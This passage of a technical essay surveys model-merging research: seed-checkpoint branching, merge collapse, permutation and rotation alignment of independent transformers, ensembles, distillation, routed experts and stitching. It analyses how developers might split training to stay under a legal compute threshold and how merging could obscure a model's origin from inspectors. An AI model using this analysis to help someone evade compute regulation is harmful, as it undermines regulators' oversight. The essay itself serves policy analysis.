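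Huang and colleagues, who work mainly at Ant Group, tested much longer branches. They started from a model with 7.9 billion weights that had already trained on 30 trillion tokens. They made up to five branches and trained each on another 600 billion tokens from the same data mixture, varying the data order or settings such as the step size between branches. They took the few checkpoints with the lowest validation loss from each branch and averaged all of these checkpoints together.

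The gains were small. The best average from a single branch scored 68.55 on a collection of 41 benchmarks. Three branches together reached 68.96, and five reached 69.08. When three branches shared the token budget of one, the score was 68.72, an improvement of 0.17 points. Huang and colleagues turned to branching because scores from a single run levelled off and then fell as training continued. For a developer in that position, training several branches is a reasonable way to use more compute, whether or not a threshold applies.

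With five branches, the seed phase accounts for 30 of 33 trillion tokens, or 91%. Its share of the compute is smaller because the branches trained on very long sequences, which take about 37 billion operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for short texts by the usual estimate of six operations per active weight. If all the pretraining used short texts, the seed phase took roughly two thirds of the compute. That is within the 60–70% range from 2022, but Huang and colleagues tested only this one branching point, so their results don't show what share would have been best.

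### How long branches can train before averaging fails

Branches can become incompatible even after a long seed phase. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, examined 22 merges of language models, each between models descended from the same published base. They classed seven of the merges as destructive, meaning that the result was more than 10 points worse than the base model on six benchmarks or had a perplexity above 100. The other 15 were harmless, with no intermediate cases.

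A merge of a mathematics model and a coding model from the Qwen2.5 family, for example, scored 49.5, compared with 68.0 for the base model, and solved none of the programming problems in one set of tests. Lee and colleagues also tried a cautious version of model soups, which adds models one at a time and keeps each only if it improves the result. Neither specialist model did, so the method returned the base model.

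They look for the cause in how much the branches disagree. For each weight, they take the change that each branch made to the base model's value and compute the variance of those changes across the branches. The mean variance, I, goes into a score:

score = c × √(I / K)

Here K is the number of branches and c is the strength of the merge, meaning how much of the average change the developer adds back to the base model. An ordinary average has c = 1. All five merges with a score above 0.0019 were destructive, but so were two with lower scores, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a merge is safe.

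To see how training length affects the score, Lee and colleagues trained two branches of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, one on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts. The score grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Merging was harmless after each branch had trained on 1 billion tokens, and the fitted curve crosses the threshold at about 7.5 billion. Rather than train that far at the original step size, they raised it fivefold and continued for another billion tokens. Both branches got better at their own subject, but the merged model fell 20 points below the base.

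The figure of 7.5 billion tokens is probably too high. Lee and colleagues used c = 0.5 for pairs, which moves the merged model only half as far from the base as an ordinary average would. By their formula, an ordinary average would double the score, so the square-root curve would reach the threshold after a quarter of the tokens, about 1.9 billion.

They also propose a repair that removes nearly all of the changes on which the branches disagree. It brings the mathematics and coding merge back to 67.8, but the remaining change is only 2.2% as large as the plain average's, so the repaired model is mostly the base model again. It kept some programming skill, slightly outperforming the base in that area. Overall, the repair does little to pool the compute that went into the two branches.

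Huang and colleagues' branches trained for 600 billion tokens, eighty times the 7.5 billion at which Lee and colleagues expect trouble, and still averaged well. The most obvious difference is that all of Huang and colleagues' branches used the same data mixture, whereas Japanese and biomedical texts push a model in different directions. Huang and colleagues also used a very long seed phase and accepted only branches whose training loss stayed within 1% of the standard run's. The models differ in size and design too. Averaging therefore does not fail at one fixed number of tokens. A developer who gave every branch a random sample of the same data could probably train for far longer than one who divided the data by subject.

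Smaller-scale experiments with fine-tuning gave similar results. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained five specialists from each of three small Qwen models, continuing to five times the length that was best for each specialist alone. Simple averaging worked best when training stopped at 25–75% of that best length, and by the end it had lost 14 to 23 points. The loss barrier between specialists stayed below 0.35, so they had apparently not left their common basin even though the average got much worse. However, the fine-tuning method restricts how far the weights can move, which may have kept the barrier low. Merging methods that discard small or conflicting changes did better with longer training, so the limit depends partly on the merging method. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) had earlier found that long fine-tuning harms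 merging in image and text models.

Frequent averaging avoids most of this drift. DiLoCo, a form of the distributed training that Rahman studied, combines the copies repeatedly. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that, with eight copies, the final loss was 2.950 when they combined every 30 steps, 2.976 at 120 steps and 3.008 at 240. Longer intervals raised the loss modestly, and separate branches are the extreme case of a long interval.

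### The seed share and the compute threshold

The seed phase limits how much a developer can gain by splitting a run, because every branch carries the whole of it. Let C be the total compute, s the seed phase's share of it, and k the number of equal branches. Each branch's history then contains

sC + (1 − s)C / k

If this has to stay below a threshold T, the total has to satisfy

C < T / (s + (1 − s)/k)

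Adding branches shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first, sC. That term alone must stay below T, so the total can never reach T/s, however many branches there are.

| Seed share | Largest total with 4 branches | With 8 branches | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 T | 4.7 T | 10 T |
| 40% | 1.8 T | 2.1 T | 2.5 T |
| 50% | 1.6 T | 1.8 T | 2 T |
| 65% | 1.4 T | 1.4 T | 1.5 T |
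| 90% | 1.1 T | 1.1 T | 1.1 T |

The European example near the beginning, with four branches and a total of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, used three times the compute of any one branch because it assumed a seed share of 11%. Li and colleagues found a share that small worthwhile only for experts run together. With the 60–70% share that worked best for averaging, eight branches would bring the total to about one and a half times the threshold.

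Even that overstates the benefit, because the table counts operations and doesn't measure model quality. With eight branches and half the compute in the seed phase, a developer could use 1.8 T in total. But in Li and colleagues' version of this case, the equal average had a perplexity of 18.0, against 14.2 for an ordinary model trained with the same total compute. A developer facing a threshold would need to compare the average with an ordinary model trained with only T, or 56% of the total. Li and colleagues did not train one, but it would probably have beaten 18.0 too, in which case the developer would have done better to train one model up to the legal limit. Branches that all use the same kind of data might do better, as the more recent results suggest, but no one has tested them with a short seed phase at a comparable scale.

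The formula also assumes a single round of branching. In a larger experiment with 64 domains, Li and colleagues started new experts from weighted averages of earlier ones. A rule that counts all the compute behind a model's weights would include the training of every expert in such an average, both for the average itself and for each new expert started from it. An inspector who traced only one line of descent would miss most of that total.

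The limit of T/s disappears if the seed is a model that someone else has already published and its compute doesn't count. The developer then has to keep only the separate training of each branch below T, and k branches allow a total of kT on top of the seed's compute. Averaging has also worked best in this case, because a published model has usually already been through a very long seed phase. The European Commission's counting rule prevents this, but a rule that ignored the seed would count far less of the training. Huang and colleagues were comparing training methods and had no reason to include the pretraining, so they leave it out of their compute totals. Counted that way, their five branches used 3 trillion tokens, although the merged model's training used 33 trillion in total.

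## Aligning models that have no common ancestor

Symmetry alignment does for large networks what swapping B's units did in the |x| example. An alignment program searches for a weight symmetry that aligns one model's weights with the other's, applies it, and then averages the two models. The symmetry leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so the alignment itself does not make the model worse.

With perfect alignment, nobody would need a seed checkpoint. The seed phase's share s in the previous section's formula would be zero, and k models, each just under the threshold T, could use almost kT in total. Eight independent models could therefore use nearly eight times the threshold, compared with 1.4 times for eight branches with a 65% seed phase. There would also be no shared checkpoint for a developer to declare or an inspector to detect.

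### The conjecture of a single basin

Entezari and colleagues proposed in 2021 that independently trained networks differ mainly in the order of their units. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) states the conjecture informally. For most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary method of training in small steps on random batches, some reordering of the units removes the barrier between any two. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which a suitable reordering exists with high probability if the networks are wide enough, meaning that they have enough units per layer. If the conjecture is right, the many basins in the landscape are mostly copies of one basin, repeated for every possible ordering.

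The restriction to SGD matters because Ainsworth and colleagues were able to construct solutions that do their task well but that no reordering can connect. Ordinary training seems to avoid such solutions, but the paper leaves open why.

### Weight matching as an assignment problem

Even if a good ordering exists, a program still has to find it. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10^3498 orderings for a small network with three layers of 512 units, and about 10^55109 for ResNet-50. Their fastest method, weight matching, looks for the ordering π of B's units that brings the two lists of weights as close together as possible:

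minimise ‖θ_A − π(θ_B)‖²

Reordering a list doesn't change its length, so this is the same as maximising the dot product of θ_A and π(θ_B).

Matching the units of models A and B is easy for a single layer if the other layers are held fixed. An algorithm scores every pair of units, one from each model, by how similar their weights are, then pairs off all the units so that the total score is as high as possible. This is called the linear assignment problem.

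Picking the highest-scoring pair first doesn't always give the highest total. Suppose A's unit 1 scores 10 with B's unit 1 and 9 with B's unit 2, while A's unit 2 scores 8 with B's unit 1 and 2 with B's unit 2. Taking the 10 first leaves only the 2, for a total of 12, but the other pairing gives 9 + 8 = 17. Standard algorithms find the best pairing in time that grows with the cube of the number of units. For 512 units, that is on the order of a hundred million operations, which a computer can do in well under a minute, even though there are about 10^1166 possible pairings.

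Several layers together are much harder. A unit's input weights are listed in the order of the units in the layer before, so the scores in one layer depend on the orderings of its neighbours. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights, and that no fast algorithm can guarantee even a result within a fixed factor of the best. (Such proofs assume, as nearly all computer scientists do, that P ≠ NP.) They use an approximate search instead:

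1. Pick a layer, hold all the others fixed, and solve its assignment problem.
2. Do the same for every other layer, in random order.
3. Repeat until no layer's ordering changes.

This method takes between a few seconds and a few minutes and needs no data, but it can stop at a good ordering of the units rather than the best one. Matching units by how they respond to training images worked about as well. Learning the ordering by reducing the loss of the averaged network worked best but took far more computation.

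### Results on image classifiers

With these methods, Ainsworth and colleagues found the first barrier-free line between two ResNets trained independently on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. They also merged two models trained on separate datasets. The merged model had a lower test loss than either parent, though not a higher accuracy, so alignment can sometimes combine what independent models have learned.

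However, Ito and colleagues report that reordering lowered the barrier enough only when ResNet-20 was 32 times its normal width and VGG-16 was four times its normal width. For classifiers of ImageNet photographs, the barrier shrank but did not disappear. The methods also failed on networks near the start of training, presumably because weight matching relies on the units having learned similar things, and at that stage they have learned very little.

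Some failures had a simpler cause, which is that averaging matched units weakens their signals because the units are similar but not identical. If two units' outputs each have a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.4, the variance of their mean is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. Averaging in the next layer weakens the signal again, and in a deep network the final layers may hardly respond to the input.

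REPAIR, a 2022 method by Jordan and colleagues, corrects the scale of the signals after averaging. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) follows it for networks with BatchNorm layers, which rescale each unit's output using a stored mean and variance. These stored values no longer fit the merged network, so Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai recompute them in one pass over the training images. Language models mostly don't need this, because their normalisation layers recalculate the scale for every token.

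### Symmetries that only transformers have

Reordering units is not enough to align transformers that have no common ancestor. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) describes several other changes that leave a transformer's outputs the same.

The most important one concerns the residual stream, the list of numbers that represents a token as it passes through the model. Each layer reads this list, computes something from it and adds the result back. Before reading, the layer normalises the list, usually with RMSNorm, which divides it by its overall size. A rotation changes the individual numbers but not the overall size: (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5. If G is a rotation matrix, then

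RMSNorm(xG) = RMSNorm(x) G

Each layer that reads from the residual stream can undo the rotation in its input weights, and each layer that writes to it can apply the rotation in its output weights, so the model does the same calculation in rotated coordinates. Some older transformers use LayerNorm rather than RMSNorm, but moving a few of LayerNorm's constants into the neighbouring weights turns it into RMSNorm. Two independent models may therefore store the same information in different directions. Reordering the coordinates cannot align them if one model stores in a single coordinate what the other spreads over hundreds.

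The attention heads allow further changes. A head decides how much attention token m should pay to token n by computing a score:

score = (x_m W_Q)(x_n W_K)ᵀ = x_m W_Q W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ

A head's attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix M and W_K by the transpose of M's inverse doesn't change them. The simplest case is M = −I, which flips the sign of both matrices. But averaging the flipped head with the original gives W_Q = 0 and W_K = 0, so every score becomes zero and the head attends equally to all the tokens available to it. W_V and W_O, the matrices that determine what a head passes on, can be changed in the same way without affecting its output. The heads can also be reordered, because the model adds up their outputs.

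Rotary position encoding, which is now common, removes some of this freedom. It represents the distance between two tokens as a rotation placed between W_Q and W_Kᵀ, so M and its inverse cancel only if M commutes with that rotation. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) identifies exactly which matrices do. For a head with 128 internal dimensions, this restriction reduces the number of free parameters in M from 16,384 to 128. An alignment program then has fewer matrices to search, but also fewer ways to make two models match.

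### Learning the alignment

Weight matching extends to these symmetries. A standard formula gives the rotation that brings the two residual streams closest, and assignment problems give the order of the heads and hidden units. But the method only compares weights and never checks whether the averaged model works. Theus and colleagues added a training stage that does:

1. Start from the weight-matching solution.
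2. Transform model B accordingly and mix it with A, in a random proportion between 40 and 60%.
3. Measure the mixture's loss on a batch of training data.
4. Adjust the rotation and the orderings slightly to lower that loss, and repeat.

Neither A nor B learns anything in this process, because the program may only choose among versions of B that give the same outputs.

The tests used small vision transformers and two six-layer GPT-2-type language models. For the vision models, the barrier on CIFAR-10 fell from 1.69 without alignment to 0.36 with weight matching and zero with learned matching. For the language models, the barriers were 4.35, 1.57 and 0.41, respectively. With the residual stream restricted to reorderings, learned matching did no better than weight matching on the language models (1.58), so the rotations were essential. Learning hardly changed the order of the heads and hidden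 units, and nearly all the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation.

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, by Tianyi Li and Zhiqiang Shen, extends this to models people might use. Their version, dual learned matching, transforms both models so that they meet somewhere in between. This makes a good solution easier to find, although Li and Shen prove that a single transformation of B could achieve the same result. They also include the invertible changes inside the attention heads, and they mix the models in every proportion during the search, not only near the middle.

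### Pythia and OLMo

The main tests use Pythia, a family of open language models from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. These are the barriers between two Pythia models with 1 billion weights each, measured on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A barrier of b multiplies perplexity by e^b.

| Method | Barrier | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 4.60 | 99 |
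| Weight matching | 4.75 | 116 |
| Learned matching | 0.42 | 1.52 |
| Dual learned matching | 0.23 | 1.26 |

Weight matching, which had helped with the six-layer models, made things slightly worse here. The learned methods greatly reduced the damage with little compute. At this size, the search used about 400 million tokens, while training each model took 300 billion. For the largest models, the search took about a day on four graphics cards.

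It is unclear whether these models are strictly independent. In each Pythia pair, EleutherAI trained one model on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on a deduplicated version, so the data overlapped heavily. Li and Shen call the models independently trained but do not say whether the two in a pair had the same random initialisation. If they did, alignment may have been easier than for two models with nothing in common. A shared initialisation would not have been enough by itself, since the barrier without alignment was 4.60.

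The results for the other large models were more mixed. Here are the perplexities of the parents and of their half-and-half averages:

| Pair | Parents | Average, unaligned | Average, dual matching | Barrier after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 and 24.5 | 3,450 | 33.8 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 17.7 and 17.6 | 1,760 | 22.3 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 15.9 and 18.1 | 6,310 | 20.4 | 0.19 |
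| Pythia-6.9B | 13.2 and 13.0 | 558 | 15.7 | 0.18 |
| HF-1.8B | 15.7 and 15.0 | 27,900 | 26.7 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | 10.8 and 11.6 | 30,600 | 51.8 | 1.53 |

(The 410M in a name stands for 410 million weights and 1B for a billion.)

Hugging Face trained one of the HF-1.8B models on the Pile and the other on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. Their barrier is more than twice that of Pythia-1B. The different data may explain this, but the architecture is different too. OLMo-7B did far worse, with the merged model's perplexity more than four times that of its parents. It is about the same size as the largest Pythia model, so size can't be the reason. Li and Shen suggest training data, initialisation and the course of optimisation as possible causes, but don't test any of them. The Pythia results are therefore a poor guide to what alignment would do for an arbitrary pair of models.

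Tran and colleagues had less success with language models. They replaced part or all of a transformer with fresh random weights, retrained it several times, and matched the resulting models using only their weights. When they replaced only the first attention layer, the retrained models could be averaged without a barrier. When they replaced the whole model, they could avoid a barrier only on small datasets. On WikiText-103, two other text collections and ImageNet, a barrier remained for every head ordering and random seed they tried. This is consistent with the table for Pythia-1B, where matching by weights alone also failed. They point out that this failure doesn't prove that no good alignment exists, since nobody can check whether a given alignment is the best one.

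### A small barrier is not a better model

For a developer trying to pool the compute of two training runs, how the merged model compares with its parents matters more than the barrier. In all of Li and Shen's language-model pairs, the half-and-half average was worse than both parents. The merged Pythia-1B has about the same perplexity as the better of the two Pythia-410M models, although training its two parents took about five times as much compute. The merged Pythia-6.9B roughly matches the better Pythia-1.4B, with about ten times the compute.

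The results on tests of knowledge and reasoning are even less favourable. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing gives 50%, the original Pythia-1B answered 71.0% of the questions correctly and the merged model 56.4%. The score fell from 83.9% to 64.4% on the science questions of SciQ, and from 56.7% to 37.2% on those of ARC-Easy. A single Pythia-410M beat the merged model on all three tests. The alignment used only WikiText and no examples of such tasks. Li and Shen think a search with a larger training budget might preserve more of the parents' abilities.

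Mixing only 10% of one Pythia-1B model into the other lowered perplexity to about 13, well below the parents' 17.7, and nearly every other pair also improved on its parents. This shouldn't be read as two models pooling their knowledge, because the search adjusted the transformations to lower the mixture's loss on WikiText, which was also used for the test. The transformations can't change what the model does at either end of the line, but they can in between. The search therefore amounts to mild fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which the parents did not receive. A fair test would compare the mixture with a single parent fine-tuned on the same text, or measure both on text that the search had not used.

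### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent language models are mixture-of-experts models, which have another symmetry. Some of their layers contain several small networks, called experts, and a router that selects which experts process each token. Reordering the experts doesn't change the model's output as long as the router's weights are reordered to match. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) align such models by first matching the experts, then matching the hidden units within each pair of experts.

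The order of the stages creates a difficulty, because two experts with the same units in different orders look unrelated at first. The researchers avoid this by comparing either the router's weights for each expert or sums over all of an expert's hidden units, neither of which depends on the order of the units. Four experts have 24 possible orderings, and in tests on image classifiers the orderings the researchers chose typically ranked between second and fifth.

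The resulting averages had low barriers on both images and text, but this is weak evidence about independent models because these models had a common ancestor. Each was a copy of the same trained transformer, with the ordinary feed-forward part of one or more layers replaced by new experts, and only these experts were trained. The rest of the network was identical in every copy, which would have kept the models' residual streams in the same coordinates.

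### Room for two networks in one

All of these methods try to make two networks similar enough to average. Ito and colleagues found in 2025 that very wide networks can be averaged without any alignment, and even after a random shuffle of their units. The reason seems to be that the two networks hardly interfere with each other. Let h_a and h_b be the outputs of a layer in networks A and B, and W_a and W_b the weights of the next layer. If the merged network's layer outputs ½(h_a + h_b), the next layer computes

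½(W_a + W_b) × ½(h_a + h_b) = ¼(W_a h_a + W_b h_b + W_a h_b + W_b h_a)

W_a h_a and W_b h_b are what the original networks would have computed. The other two terms are interference, in which one network's weights act on the other's signals. If these interference terms are close to zero, both computations continue side by side, and the merged network outputs roughly the sum of the two networks' outputs. The signal shrinks at every layer, but this changes only how confident the predictions are, not which class ranks highest, and rescaling once at the end corrects it.

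Interference is small when each network uses only a few of its available directions, and wide networks have more of them. Training also has to keep the weights simple. The effect disappeared when Ito and colleagues weakened weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training.

The ResNet-20 networks were 32 times their normal width, and those based on VGG-11, another image classifier, were 16 times theirs. Since a weight matrix grows in both dimensions, 16 times the width means roughly 256 times as many weights. Even at these extreme widths, accuracy halfway between two networks was 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points lower than the originals' accuracy.

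In their 2026 paper, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai reduced the width needed by choosing an ordering that minimizes interference. This is nearly the opposite of weight matching, which lines the two networks up. With their method, averaging two VGG-11 networks of normal width, each about 86.7% accurate on CIFAR-10, gave a network with 87.1% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for weight matching and 60.9% for plain averaging. The gain over the parents is smaller than the variation between pairs, but the merged network lost no accuracy.

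They also merged two ResNet-20 classifiers, each 16 times the normal width, one trained only on the first five classes of CIFAR-10 and the other only on the last five. The merged network scored 83.3% on images from all ten classes, compared with 79.5% for averaging the two networks' outputs. Each of the five outputs stood for two classes, one from each half, which makes the task easier than telling all ten apart. They also added the weights instead of averaging them, to stop the signal from shrinking. This is the clearest case in this section of a merge combining what independent networks had learned.

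All of these tests used small image classifiers, and Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai leave language models to future work. Alignment will probably be less successful with language models. A classifier many times wider than its task requires has plenty of unused capacity, but a developer training a language model close to a compute threshold has good reason to leave little unused, because extra width adds compute to every training step.

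### Does averaging still need a common ancestor?

Averaging does not always require a common ancestor. Independent image classifiers can be merged without one, in some cases with no loss of accuracy. For language models, alignment has reduced the failure from total to moderate. The best averages of large models are now usable but worse than the models that went into them, and a developer who wants to get round a compute threshold needs an average that is better. Averaging branches of a shared checkpoint can achieve this, and it produced small gains after 30 trillion tokens of shared training.

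Models can be aligned without a shared checkpoint, but they must still have compatible architectures, the same number of dimensions and the same tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens). Theus and colleagues did align two vision transformers of different widths, but the loss rose near the smaller model, and the mixtures that worked consisted mostly of the larger one. The learned methods also need text and some further optimisation.

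A shared specification is much weaker evidence of coordination than a shared ancestor. Developers who have never been in contact often copy the same published architecture and tokeniser, so a match gives an inspector little reason to think they are working together. A specification is also a short document, and once developers have agreed on it, they don't need to exchange weights until the end.

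If inspectors find that two large language models are independent, they currently have fairly good reason to think that nobody could usefully average them. That could change quickly. Learned matching went from six-layer models to models with nearly 7 billion weights in about a year, and Li and Shen warn that better merging could help people hide where a model came from. Li and Shen also did not train their merged models further. Theus and colleagues mention an older alignment method whose merged networks, after some further training, performed nearly as well as the originals run together. If the same were true of large language models, the need for a common ancestor would provide less protection than the current gap between a merged model and its parents suggests.

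## Combining models without averaging their weights

Alignment is meant to make independently trained models suitable for weight averaging. Developers can also combine models without averaging their weights, and some of these methods have never required a common ancestor. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens of web text, giving each model its own random initialisation and data order. They then either averaged the models' weights or ran the models together and averaged their outputs.

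They repeated the comparison with copies of Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta with 3 billion weights, after training each copy further on the same mathematical texts. The scores below are average percentages. The independent models were tested on ARC-Easy, PIQA and SciQ, and the Llama copies on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Models | Method | One model | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
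| Independent | Weights averaged | 58.5 | 35.4 | 34.7 |
| Independent | Outputs averaged | 58.5 | 60.4 | 62.5 |
| Copies of Llama | Weights averaged | 35.8 | 38.9 | 41.0 |
| Copies of Llama | Outputs averaged | 35.8 | 38.8 | 40.4 |

Guessing would score about 33% on the first three tests, so averaging the weights of independent models destroyed nearly everything they had learned. For the Llama copies, averaging the weights worked slightly better than running the copies together. These copies shared nearly all of their training, so we can't tell from this experiment how little shared training would have been enough for averaging to work.

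### Running models together

An output ensemble keeps its models separate and combines their predictions for each token. Kim and colleagues average the logarithms of the probabilities from K models:

p(token) ∝ exp[(1/K) × (ln p₁(token) + … + ln p_K(token))]

The sign ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose one model gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, while another gives each 0.5. The ensemble gives "cat" 0.67 and "dog" 0.33.

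Kim and colleagues found that eight independently trained models run together as an ensemble had a loss of 3.32, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of the same size. Three models were enough to beat 3.43, their estimate for an infinitely large single model trained on the same tokens. Their explanation, taken from earlier theoretical work, is that data often contains several features that would each be enough for a prediction, but a single model tends to learn only one of them, and separately trained models learn different ones. When they trained ten models jointly as one ensemble, its loss was only 0.02 better than a single model's. The differences between independent models that make averaging their weights fail seem to be what makes an ensemble useful.

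In these experiments, text was scarce and compute was unlimited. A developer close to a compute threshold may well have plenty of text but limited compute. Li and colleagues' ensembles of models trained on random portions of the data did worse than one ordinary model trained with the same total compute. But this developer can't legally train that bigger model, and an ensemble of several models just under the threshold would probably still beat any one of them.

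The models in an ensemble can have different weights and vocabularies, but a shared vocabulary makes them much easier to combine because their predictions must be about the same units of text. If one tokeniser treats "unhappy" as a single token and another splits it into "un" and "happy", the models' probabilities are not directly comparable, as *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains. One solution is to map every model's vocabulary onto a combined one. Another is to convert each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, the unit in which computers store text. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) gives an exact conversion for one common type of tokeniser, and warns that mapping vocabularies can distort a model's outputs. Exact conversion can be slow. In *TokSuite* (2025), an evaluation using another exact method took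 several hours for 40 examples, instead of the usual few minutes.

Most of the extra computation comes when people use the ensemble, because eight models need about eight times the computation of one for every token. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) reduces this by picking one model at random for each token and sampling from that model's predictions alone. Each possible token is then as likely to be chosen as if the ensemble had averaged all the models' probabilities, though this doesn't hold for ensembles that average logarithms of probabilities. The server still has to keep every model available, and before its next turn each model has to process the tokens the others have generated.

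### Training a new model on the outputs

Distillation avoids the cost of running many models by training a new one, the student, on the outputs of the others, the teachers. Kim and colleagues did this with an ensemble of eight:

1. Train eight teachers with 300 million weights each.
2. Have them generate text without any prompt.
3. Train a student of the same size from a fresh random initialisation, on one part real text to nine parts generated text.

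The student's loss was 3.36. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best ordinary model, with an eighth of the weights.

But well over half of that improvement may not come from pooling. When Kim and colleagues used just one teacher, with a loss of 3.71, the student reached 3.44, already much better than the best ordinary model's 3.57. The other seven teachers and a longer training run together lowered the loss by only another 0.08. The student also had to be trained on real text. Without it, the student of a single teacher had a loss of 4.07, worse than the teacher's.

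Distillation also took a lot of compute. The student of the eight teachers trained on 33.4 billion tokens, counting repeats. Going by Kim and colleagues' settings, each teacher trained on about 6.7 billion, so the student took roughly five times as much training compute as any one teacher. If each teacher had been just under a compute threshold, the student would have been far above it. Kim and colleagues assumed unlimited compute, so they had no reason to use less. The student of the single teacher needed only 6.7 billion tokens, so it may be possible to distil several teachers with less compute.

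A student that learns from generated text doesn't need to share its teachers' architecture or vocabulary. Some forms of distillation use the teacher's full list of probabilities instead of its text, which normally requires the student and teacher to have matching tokens. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) avoids this requirement by converting the teacher's predictions into probabilities for the 256 possible next bytes.

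### Routed models

An ensemble's models remain separate networks, so a developer can't fine-tune them as one. Routed models solve this by putting parts of several models into one mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) keeps each model's feed-forward parts separate and averages the rest of the weights.

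They made three copies of Llama-2 7B, an older Meta model with 7 billion weights, and trained them separately on mathematics (201 billion tokens), code (210 billion) and Wikipedia (42 billion). Then they built a model with four feed-forward parts in every layer, one from each copy and one from the original. A new router chooses two of them for each token x and sets the coefficients g:

output = g₁ × FF₁(x) + g₂ × FF₂(x) + g₃ × FF₃(x) + g₄ × FF₄(x)

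The coefficients of the two unused experts are zero. Finally, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained the combined model on all the data for another 80 billion tokens.

Branch-Train-MiX scored 47.9 on average across tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and reasoning, compared with 40.7 for the original Llama-2 7B. A single model trained further on the same data scored 44.5, and Branch-Train-Merge, which ran the separate copies together, scored 43.4. Training after the split took 926 GPU-days, 23% of them for joint training. Because the method averages the attention weights, it still relies on a common ancestor.

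Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed the joint training so that organisations such as hospitals could contribute to a model without handing over their data. Each data owner starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens. The owner places a copy of the model's feed-forward parts beside the originals, freezes the originals and the attention weights, and trains only the copy and its row of the router. The new modules can later work together because each has learned to work with the same frozen public model. Merging them means putting the modules side by side and stacking the router rows.

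With seven modules, each trained on 50 billion tokens, the average score on 31 tasks rose from 42.4 for the public model to 51.3. A short extra training run for the router alone, on public data, raised it to 52.4. The abstract gives a relative improvement of 41%, but the rise from 42.4 to 52.4 is 24%. The combined model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them for any one token, so it takes more compute to run than the public model. A shared origin alone was not enough for the modules to work well together. In a smaller test with four experts, the score fell from 46.7 to 38.8 if the modules had not trained beside the frozen model.

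The seed phase limits the total compute of both methods, as it does for averaging. In FlexOlmo, the public model accounts for about 70% of training tokens. But routing can combine models that have drifted too far apart to average. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started from a chat model that scored 31.3 and trained specialists in mathematics, coding, tool use and safety. Averaging the specialists gave a score of 6.5 when their training included long runs on mathematics and code, despite their common ancestor. Branch-Train-MiX scored 46.7, and the paper's own method, which trains only the router after merging, scored 49.1.

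Whether routed models need a common ancestor is less clear. In *Symphony-MoE*, Wang, Peng and Yu (2025) combined four experts based on three Qwen models. They first reordered the experts' hidden units by how the units responded to the same text, much as researchers do when aligning image classifiers, and then trained everything together. With 1.5 billion weights per expert, the combined model scored 44.1. The best single expert scored 41.0, and Branch-Train-MiX scored 33.9 with the same experts.

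Wang and colleagues describe only one of the three Qwen models as having a completely different pretraining history. They also did not rotate the models' residual streams, a step that was essential when Theus and colleagues aligned independent language models. Either the joint training corrected much of the mismatch, or the Qwen models are more closely related than their version numbers suggest. I don't consider this good evidence that independent models can be routed together.

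### Stitching and merging different architectures

Stitching runs the early layers of one model, passes the result through a small trained connecting layer, and finishes with the late layers of another model. Neither model's weights change, and the two can have different widths. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, joined two image models, one trained on pictures alone and the other on pictures with text. When they joined the models after the second of 24 layers, training the connecting layer directly on the task gave 25.1% accuracy. Training it first to reproduce the second model's final output raised this to 51.7%. With the join at layer 22, accuracy was about 72% whichever model supplied the early layers. Inserting the same extra layer into one model alone gave lower accuracy, so the two models complemented each other.

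Stitched language models have not shown such gains. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used a simple linear map to join models of different sizes from the same family. The first half of GPT-2 small followed by the second half of GPT-2 medium had a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. A pair of Google's Gemma 2 models did worse, with a loss of 3.28 when combined, compared with 2.52 and 2.36 separately. Chen and colleagues wanted to transfer tools for interpreting models, not to build a better model, so someone who focused on performance might get better results.

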